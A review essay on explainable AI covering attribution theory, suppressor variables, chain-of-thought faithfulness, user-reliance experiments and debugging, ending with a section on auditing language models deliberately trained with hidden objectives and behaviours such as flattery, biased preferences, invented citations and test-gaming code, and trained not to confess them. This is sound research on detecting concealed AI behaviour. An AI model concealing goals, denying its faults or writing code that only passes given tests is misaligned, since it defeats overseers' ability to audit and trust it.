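### What an attribution cannot reveal

People often want to know how a model would respond to a change. The applicant, for example, may want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of attributions cannot reliably answer such questions. The class covers every method with two properties, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both:

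- *Completeness:* the contributions add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the baseline. In the loan example, −10, −7.5 and −4 add up to −21.5.
- *Linearity:* if the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each input, then each input's contribution depends only on its own part.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the input can vary continuously around the case being explained, and that the baseline includes values further away. They also assume a type of model flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

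The loan example shows the problem if the bank replaces the income part of its formula with a curve and uses the average income of €3,000 as the baseline. In one version, the curve rises steadily from 50 points at €2,500, the applicant's income, to 60 points at €3,000. In another, it starts at the same 50 points but falls to 45 at €2,700 before climbing to 60 at €3,000. In both versions, her income contributes 50 − 60 = −10 points. But another €100 a month would raise her score in the first version and lower it in the second, and nobody could tell from the −10 which would happen.

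The theorem says that such a pair of models always exists. Take any two ways in which the model might behave near the applicant, and any rule for telling them apart from the attribution alone. Call the rule's worst-case chance of recognising one behaviour its specificity, and its worst-case chance of recognising the other its sensitivity. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule can therefore guarantee a better result than guessing.

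This result covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit applications) and three of pictures. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output responded to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no better than chance on pictures.

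Plain gradients thus passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests on pictures but failed Bilodeau and colleagues' tests. The results are compatible. A gradient comes directly from the network's weights, so it changes when they do. But it describes only the effect of a tiny change to an input, and Bilodeau and colleagues were interested in changes of up to a tenth of an input's range.

Their theorem still leaves several ways to learn how a model responds to its inputs. For a linear model such as the bank's original formula, all these methods recover how the output responds to each input, if the user knows how to read them. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input many times and look at the output. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of models that respond to a ten-pixel watermark, with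 no false alarms, if the output never changes too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but a bank that wants to know the effect of income alone needs very few.

The theorem also does not show that SHAP's figures are false. The −10 is a correct share of the gap between the applicant and the baseline, but reading it as advice is a mistake.

### Inputs the model needs but the outcome does not

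Even an explanation that is true to the model can mislead people about the world. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use the patient's age to adjust the reading. Age then affects the model's calculation, although a doctor could learn nothing about the risk of disease from age alone. Such an input, called a suppressor variable, is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model remove irrelevant variation from an input that is related.

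The simplest case has two inputs:

*x*₁ = *y* − *x*₂

Here *y* is the outcome to predict, and *x*₂, the suppressor, is unrelated to it. The best model is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which recovers *y* exactly and gives both inputs a weight of 1. In a noisier version, if the noise in the two inputs has a correlation of 0.8 and is twice as large in the informative input, the best linear model gives the suppressor 1.6 times as much weight as the informative input, with the opposite sign.

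*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports simulations in which many popular methods assigned importance to suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues then derived the same result mathematically for most of the methods they studied, using a problem with two inputs, in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). The methods affected include SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations.

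An attribution may give weight to a patient's age even though older patients are no more likely to have the disease. A test that removes inputs will not flag this, because the predictions get worse without age. A planted-answer test will count it as a mistake if only inputs related to the disease are correct answers. The attribution describes the model accurately, since the formula contains age. But a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that older patients are more likely to have the disease, or to reject a good model because she knows that they are not.

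Haufe and colleagues apply the same point to discrimination. A hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex either to predict job performance or to remove the effect of sex from another input, which makes its output depend less on sex. The weight alone does not show which. Interpretable models have the same problem, so a judge or regulator who can read every weight, as Rudin wants, may still misunderstand why the model uses an input.

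How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Haufe and colleagues say suppressors are common in real data, but according to the 2021 simulation study, their effect on explanations is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. Some methods are designed to avoid the problem. One, called Pattern, relates the model's output to each input separately and correctly gives no importance to the suppressor in the simple examples. Its newer versions extend this to more complex models, but only under certain conditions.

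### Reasons in a language model's own words

A language model's written reasoning does not give each input a score, so these tests need adapting. Suppose a bank has a language model assess loan applications and explain its decisions. An auditor could submit the same application several times under each of two names. If the decision depends on the name but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the decision. The auditor could also alter the reasoning, such as by inserting an arithmetic error, and have the model continue from there. If the decision never changes, it probably did not depend on that part of the reasoning.

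A model could pass the second test and fail the first. Its written calculation might lead to its decision, but the applicant's name might have influenced the figures in that calculation, so the written reasoning would be only part of the cause.

Turpin and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chain of thought often fails to capture how a model reached its answer, as Afroogh and colleagues report. The models of that time are now outdated, and developers now train models to reason at length before they answer. Anthropic stated its conclusion about these newer models in the title of a 2025 paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

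There is still no agreed test of faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that researchers have proposed several incompatible notions of it for chains of thought. They cite this research as a good example of making claims testable, but not as evidence that chains of thought are generally faithful. A high score on one test would not establish that an explanation is faithful, since the auditor's two experiments could give opposite results for the same model.

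### How much faithfulness a purpose needs

Afroogh and colleagues see a paradox in explaining complex models, because an explanation cannot be both true to the model and simple enough for most people to understand. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a short account of a whole neural network. But a short statement about one decision can be exactly true. "With no missed payment, you would have scored 56" is incomplete but not false, and the bank can check it by running the application again without the missed payment.

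The applicant needs this kind of accuracy about her own case, and knowing that an explanation method is faithful on average would not help her much. Afroogh and colleagues note that explanatory models tend to be least accurate near the boundary between one decision and another, where people most need them. They also cite evidence that explanations can be less accurate for some groups than for others, such as groups defined by race or gender.

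Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model and still useless, for example if the person would have to be younger to get a different result. In their medical example, a saliency map correctly highlights a lesion that the radiologist has already found but does not help her diagnose it.

How faithful an explanation must be depends on its purpose. A bank that owes an applicant its real reasons needs a faithful explanation. An engineer looking for faults can tolerate some false leads, because he can test each one on the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output may not need the explanation to be faithful at all.

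A faithful explanation of the model is not enough for some purposes, because the question is partly about the data. Haufe and colleagues compare a developer who wants to remove unused inputs with a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring. The developer needs only a faithful list of the inputs the model uses, and has good reason to keep a suppressor (an input that improves predictions without itself being related to the outcome). The regulator would also have to find out how those inputs are related to each other and to performance at work, which would require the employer's records as well as its model.

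## Whether explanations improve users' decisions and trust

An explanation can accurately describe how a bank's model works without helping a loan officer notice when the model is wrong. Researchers test whether explanations help by having people make the same kind of decision with and without them. The results are mostly disappointing, but they vary, partly because researchers have measured different things.

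### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, and the officer relies on the model when she follows its advice. Accuracy is the share of her final decisions that are right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to rely on a system they don't much trust, or may trust a system just because it tends to agree with them.

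Suppose the officer approves or refuses 100 applications, and the model's advice is right on 80 of them. Because she has only two options, she is right whenever she rejects wrong advice.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she follows (out of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong advice she follows (out of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Agreement with the model | 90 | 97 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 81 |

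With the advice alone, she makes 82 correct decisions, 76 by following the model and 6 by rejecting it. With explanations, she follows three more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones, so her total falls to 81. Over-reliance, the share of wrong advice she follows, rises from 70% to 90%. She might well say that she trusts the model more. A researcher who measured only trust or agreement would conclude that the explanations had worked.

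Extra agreement with the model does more good when the model is more accurate. If the model were right on 90 applications and the officer accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, explanations would raise her average from 88.5 correct decisions to 89.9. They would still make her worse at telling good advice from bad, and the bank would do slightly better by always following the model.

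Researchers look for "appropriate reliance", which means that users follow right advice and reject wrong advice because they can tell them apart. Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of this, since users might have reached the same decision on their own. A common solution is to have people answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. In cases where the two disagree, researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right, and how often they keep their own when the AI is wrong.

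*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment with a chat assistant that explained an AI's advice. Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its advice when it was right, but also less likely to keep their own answer when it was wrong. Trust was not significantly related to accuracy.

### People and AI of equal skill

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identifies a problem with many early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In the studies it compares, the AI alone did better than people with the AI's help. For example, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will tend to improve their results, even if it doesn't help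 them recognise the AI's mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues chose three tasks in which people and AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive in one task, did the same for book reviews in another, and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test in the third. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and told them after each answer whether they were correct. For the reviews, they added a bonus that nobody could earn just by following the AI.

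Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation consisted of highlighted words or phrases. For the law questions, it was a short argument that the researchers wrote themselves, because they found no program at the time that could produce reasonable ones.

| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
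| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with highlights supporting the AI's answer | 88% |

The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant, and in the other two tasks explanations didn't help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence either. Unlike in the earlier studies, people and AI together did better than either alone, but they did just as well without explanations. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as it did for the loan officer.

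Some participants saw explanations in which a researcher had picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, but these did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews. Even so, on beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

The AI's confidence scores were a strong alternative to explanations because they indicated where it was likely to be wrong. Of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews, seven were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. A participant who worked carefully on those 25 and followed the AI on the rest could have avoided nearly all its errors. The researchers had corrected the confidence scores beforehand because the originals were unreliable. A bank that used uncorrected scores might not get the same benefit.

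Of these explanations, the arguments for the law questions are the most similar to what a chatbot writes today. The researchers wrote one for each answer they needed to support, in the same tone and at the same length, so the argument for a wrong answer read much like one for a right answer. Chatbot users may face the same difficulty, since a chatbot can write fluent reasons for a mistake.

### What 74 studies add up to

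*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores accounted for the differences between studies.

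Berger and colleagues suspected that most of these experiments had given people no chance to learn. The typical participant had no practice and answered about 30 questions in one session without finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants this feedback. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, separating the results by whether people received feedback and whether they received explanations. The table gives the gap, in standard deviations, between the performance of the person and AI together and that of the better of the two alone.

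| | Results pooled | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can also learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The last row rests on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments could establish the cause.

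The table also does not compare people who had explanations with people who did not. A negative gap means one party would have done better alone, which could be true even if explanations helped a little. Bansal and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment with feedback and found that explanations gave no benefit beyond what the confidence scores already provided.

### Mistakes that users can see

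Explanations have clearly reduced over-reliance in some experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) had people find the way out of a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and it went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

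In the first of five studies, 340 people worked on mazes of different sizes. On small and medium mazes, seeing the highlighted route made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route followed wrong suggestions less often and chose the right exit more often.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the effort and benefit of each option. A person can follow the AI, solve the maze herself or check the AI's route. A small maze is so easy to solve that the AI's route saves her almost no effort, but a large one is hard enough that many people accept the suggestion unless checking it is much easier. Later studies support this account. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right, up") did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation, but when the route turned blue after passing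 through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps a person decide only as far as it lets her verify that the AI's answer is correct. A route through a maze does this, because anyone can check it without solving the maze. In their view, an account of how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't, and most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method.

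Lending is one of these tasks. The refused applicant's income put her 10 points behind the average applicant, but the officer cannot use this figure to verify that she would fail to repay, which only time could show. The officer can check the facts that went into the score, such as the missed payment, so explanations are more likely to help the officer catch wrong inputs than wrong predictions.

Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. Suppose the officer would be right about 60% of applications alone, the model is right about 80%, and she can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. Her best strategy is to follow the model every time, but researchers judging by outcome would count every wrong recommendation she followed as over-reliance. High over-reliance may therefore mean that people had no way to check the recommendations,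 rather than that they were careless.

### Whether users look

Even when users could find an AI's mistakes, they also have to look for them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, recommended a replacement and explained how much carbohydrate it would cut and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the cases, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which participants could have noticed by comparing the list with the photograph.

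In these cases, people without the AI picked the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time, while people who saw its suggestions and explanations did so only 8% of the time. Everyone who saw a suggestion also got an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether the explanations made this drop in accuracy worse, but they were far from enough to prevent it.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found more direct evidence that people skip explanations. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. About three-quarters also got an explanation. The researchers had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction.

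Spillner and colleagues admit that this was a harsh test. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, in which everyone had already picked the answer the AI then suggested, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people took only about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them. This saves effort sensibly, but it makes an explanation unlikely to expose a mistake that the person and the AI have both made.

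Skipping the explanations did not seem to reduce people's accuracy. It rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, and people who answered within two seconds were right at least as often as those who took longer. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so on average participants would have done about as well by copying it.

The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes reduce over-reliance. In the maze experiments, raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced it. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite in an experiment with 52 people, who diagnosed a bone disease in imaginary creatures from pictures. He told some of them that the disease was life-threatening and offered them a larger bonus that was harder to keep. This group took longer over their diagnoses than the others and followed wrong advice more often. Both groups gave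 the AI the same median trust rating, so a questionnaire would have missed the difference.

The AI in Johnson's experiment gave no explanations, so his result does not show how explanations would have affected his participants. It does suggest that effort helps only if people can find evidence of whether an answer is right. A person who studies a maze for longer can see whether the route crosses a wall. But Johnson suggests his participants could not easily confirm their own judgment, and under pressure they deferred to the AI.

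### Who takes part and what they do

Very little of this evidence comes from people who make such decisions for a living. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 used novices. Online participants who are paid a few dollars to label beer reviews differ from loan officers in what they know and in the consequences they face for mistakes.

Expertise matters because a person who knows the answer can recognise a bad suggestion without much help. The book review results in Bansal and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this. The AI's mistakes were mostly on reviews that people found easy, and explaining its answer raised participants' accuracy on the reviews it got wrong by 5% instead of lowering it. The researchers suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less. An experienced officer might likewise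 benefit from an explanation that would mislead a trainee, but she might also read it less carefully because she has seen hundreds like it.

Researchers sometimes replace the decision with a proxy task, such as guessing what the AI will answer. This tests whether people understand the AI, but someone who can predict its advice may still not know when that advice is wrong. Spillner and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found that neither results on proxy tasks nor people's own ratings predicted results on real decisions.

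### Empty explanations and explanations that teach

If people do better with an explanation than without one, the mere presence of text may be the reason. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. When participants made a mistake during practice, an AI recommended the best move. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third group got the recommendation and a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then solved more puzzles without help.

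Scores combined speed with the number of moves people tried, and higher was better.

| | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the group with empty explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none, which on its own would have made the empty explanations look effective. On the test, people who had received useful explanations did significantly better than those who had received empty ones, but not significantly better than those who had received none. The test scores come from 70 of the 97 people who tried it, because the researchers excluded unfinished or very slow attempts.

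Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups studied by Shymanski and colleagues, so their data do not support their claim that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of quality. The data do show that ratings did not distinguish useful explanations from empty ones, since people who had learned something from the useful explanations did not rate them as more explanatory than the empty ones.

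Unlike most explanations in the other experiments, the useful ones in this study taught people about chess rather than about the AI. Someone who has learned to see a fork can find the next one herself. For the loan officer, the equivalent would be a lesson about lending, such as that a single missed payment shortly after a change of bank is often an administrative error. Feature attributions don't contain such lessons, so someone who knows about lending would have to write them.

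Explanations that teach also work best with feedback, if Berger and colleagues are right, but loan officers get very little of it. An officer may wait years to learn whether an approved applicant repays, and never learns whether a refused one would have. A bank could train its officers on old loans with known outcomes, but those loans all went to people it had approved.

### Making people think first

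Another approach is to keep the same explanation but change how the system presents it. Buçinca and colleagues tried three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to interrupt quick, automatic judgments. Depending on the design, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
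|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% |

The designs reduced over-reliance considerably, but when the AI was wrong, people using them were still right much less often than people without AI, who were right 49% of the time. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right because they had become more sceptical of all its advice, good and bad. A bank might accept this trade-off if following a wrong recommendation cost much more than rejecting a right one.

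Forcing people to think has other drawbacks. Participants found these designs more complex, and they tended to prefer and trust the AI most in the conditions where they performed worst when it was wrong. The benefits also varied between people. When Buçinca and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it had both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing significantly improved performance on the cases the AI got wrong for people who enjoy mental effort, but not for people who don't.

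Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six kinds of support for people planning meals for diabetes, including written explanations, confidence levels and questions from the AI that encouraged them to reflect. Across all six groups, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 94 of the 203 cases in which the AI then gave wrong advice. The experiment provides weaker evidence about which support works best, because each group had only 18 people and the abstract and results section disagree about which kinds improved accuracy.

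### Evidence for both sides

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that AI systems give people the evidence for and against each option and leave them to judge, rather than give only evidence that supports the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar approach. In one condition, they highlighted words that suggested a positive review and words that suggested a negative one in different colours. In another, they showed both sides only when the AI was unsure.

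Showing people both sides when the AI was unsure made them agree with it less often, as intended. The AI made most of its mistakes in those cases, but these people were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that doubting the AI was not enough, because people still had to work out the right answer themselves. They also had to notice the AI's rare high-confidence mistakes, for which they saw only one side.

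The AI recommended an answer in all these conditions, so the experiment does not test what would happen if the AI only presented evidence. A loan officer who saw only evidence could not over-rely on a recommendation, but she would have to weigh the evidence on every application, which would take longer. She would also lose the model's advice on applications where its judgment is better than hers.

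## Whether explanations help developers and auditors find faults

A loan officer can rarely check an explanation against the facts, but the bank's engineers can test it on the model. Explanations should therefore be more useful for finding faults than for making lending decisions, because a misleading explanation wastes only the time engineers spend testing it.

### Faults that people found by looking

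The best-known success is the discovery that a pneumonia model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. People caught this mistake by reading an interpretable model, so the case supports interpretable models rather than post-hoc methods.

Post-hoc methods have helped find faults in image classifiers. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow in the background, an example cited in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). In 2019 Badgeley and colleagues showed a similar fault in a network trained to detect hip fractures, which relied on the type of scanner.

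As with the pneumonia model, the usual accuracy test would probably have missed both faults. Pictures of wolves on grass would have exposed the first fault, but only someone who already suspected that the model was relying on the snow would think of collecting them.

### Explanation, access or effort

These cases do not show how often explanations reveal faults, because people seldom write up a faulty model whose explanations looked fine. They also do not show whether the explanations were needed to find the faults. An engineer who spends a week studying explanations is also spending that time with the model, and might have found the fault just by trying unusual inputs.

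To distinguish between these possibilities, a bank could plant a fault in a copy of its neural network, such as a large penalty for applications from one branch. It could then give four groups of engineers the same number of hours to find the fault.

| Group | What the engineers get |
|---|---|
| Scores only | The network's scores on past applications |
| Access | The same, and they can run the network on any application they like |
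| Attributions | The same as the access group, plus feature attributions |
| Scrambled attributions | The same as the access group, plus attributions with the input names mixed up |

If the attributions group found the fault more often than the access group, the attributions would have helped. If scrambled attributions helped just as much, the content of the attributions would not have mattered, and the engineers may have looked harder because they had charts. Some engineers in each group should also get a network with no fault, since an engineer who suspects every network will flag all the faulty ones.

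### Cues that nobody is looking for

Adebayo and colleagues ran experiments with several of these features, planting false cues in training pictures and testing whether explanations would reveal them. In one set of hand X-rays, they added the hospital tag "MGH" to every picture of a patient who had not reached puberty. They called the resulting network faulty if adding the tag to other patients' X-rays made it answer "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also trained sound networks that ignored the tag. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

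The table compares saliency maps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical.

| Method | Faulty network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network did not, so an engineer could not safely conclude from the highlighting that the network was using the tag. Guided Backpropagation scored highest in both columns, which fits its earlier failure in randomisation tests. None of the methods reliably revealed that a network relied on background blur.

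These X-rays all carried the tag. An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at X-rays without one, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the faulty and sound networks' maps of untagged pictures. They conclude that the maps do not reveal the fault. Their figures are less clear, since the similarity scores for three of the four methods were between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb. But an engineer would normally have no sound network to compare with, and a difference between the two maps would not point her to a tag that is in neither picture.

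Their experiment with people is better evidence. They asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and some were warned about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers.

| | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
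|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept-based method (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led participants to reject the faulty classifier, and only when they had been warned. This is true if rejection means a median rating below 3. But unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations still rated the faulty classifier lower than the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate, which might be enough to make an engineer investigate. People who saw influential training pictures gave every classifier the same middling rating, so the pictures did not help them tell a faulty classifier from a sound one.

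TCAV measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user names in advance. It can therefore confirm that a network relies on a tag, but only if someone already suspects it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues.

### Data scientists with charts

People may not recognise a fault even when a chart shows it plainly. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six had charts of an interpretable model, and the other five had SHAP charts of a black box. The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so that predicted income jumped at 38.

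| Problem | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not fit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
| Two inputs carry the same information | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories for working hours | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

People can notice the first two problems without a chart, by thinking about the question. The other four are faults in the data, and participants succeeded in finding them in 11 of 44 chances, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as a success. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant said of the jump at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

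Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the names of the inputs rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and considered it just as ready for use. Whether or not the names were rearranged, people read the interpretable model's charts more accurately than SHAP's.

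Both studies show that making a fault visible is not enough to ensure that people find it, and this applies to interpretable models too. Everyone in the studies had an explanation tool, so the results don't show whether people would have found fewer faults without one.

Practitioners' own reports are more favourable. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53% named debugging as a goal of a recent explainability project, and 76% said the methods had helped at least moderately. But 44% did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

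### Hidden behaviour in language models

In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it, to test whether auditors could detect a fault that a model conceals. Four teams tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded. Four attempts are too few to show which tools led to success, and the same teams cannot repeat the test because they now know the objective.

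Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an attempt to get round this by giving the same task to an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used the interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and the search of training data were key to success. But Anthropic had developed the agent on the same task, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

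In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained versions of one open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests or inventing citations. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess. This produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

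| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

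The three best tools do not examine the model's internals. Tools that read or altered the internals helped only with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, and they lowered success by nearly four points with models that had the stronger training. Making a model more honest did harm because it often confessed to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

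These results may not contradict Anthropic's. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the earlier exercise also inspired their use of documents for training, and that models trained this way were the ones interpretability tools helped with. A developer cannot know in advance whether a real fault will resemble the faults in those models.

Unlike most others, this experiment compared the same agent with and without each tool, but it does not fully separate the effect of a tool from the effect of extra effort. The helper model wrote many prompts and ran them all, and this work did not count towards the agent's budget. Without the helper, the agent left raw text completion unused in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The helper's additional work may therefore explain much of the gain. Every model tested also had a planted behaviour, so the experiment does not measure how often each tool would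 lead an auditor to report a fault in a sound model.

### Sparse autoencoders and practical tests

Sparse autoencoders are among the tools that did little for the agent overall. They break down a model's internal activity into components that people can try to name. Strengthening or weakening a component that stands for flattery, for example, should change how much the model flatters. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2025), among others, who found that sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at steering models in this way.

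A component that steers a model poorly may still help find faults. On some models that had learned to oppose AI regulation, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose components pointed to regulation and criticism of government. With other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. In another case, the autoencoder picked out a component for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was close to the model's hidden tendency to write programs that pass only the given tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed it.

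Researchers disagree about whether to judge work on model internals by such results. Moshkovitz and colleagues want evidence that explanation methods help with tasks such as debugging and auditing. They reject the comparison with deep learning, where practice also came before theory, because deep learning produced measurable improvements from the start. However, they exempt research that aims only to understand how networks work, because they accept that understanding can be a goal in itself.

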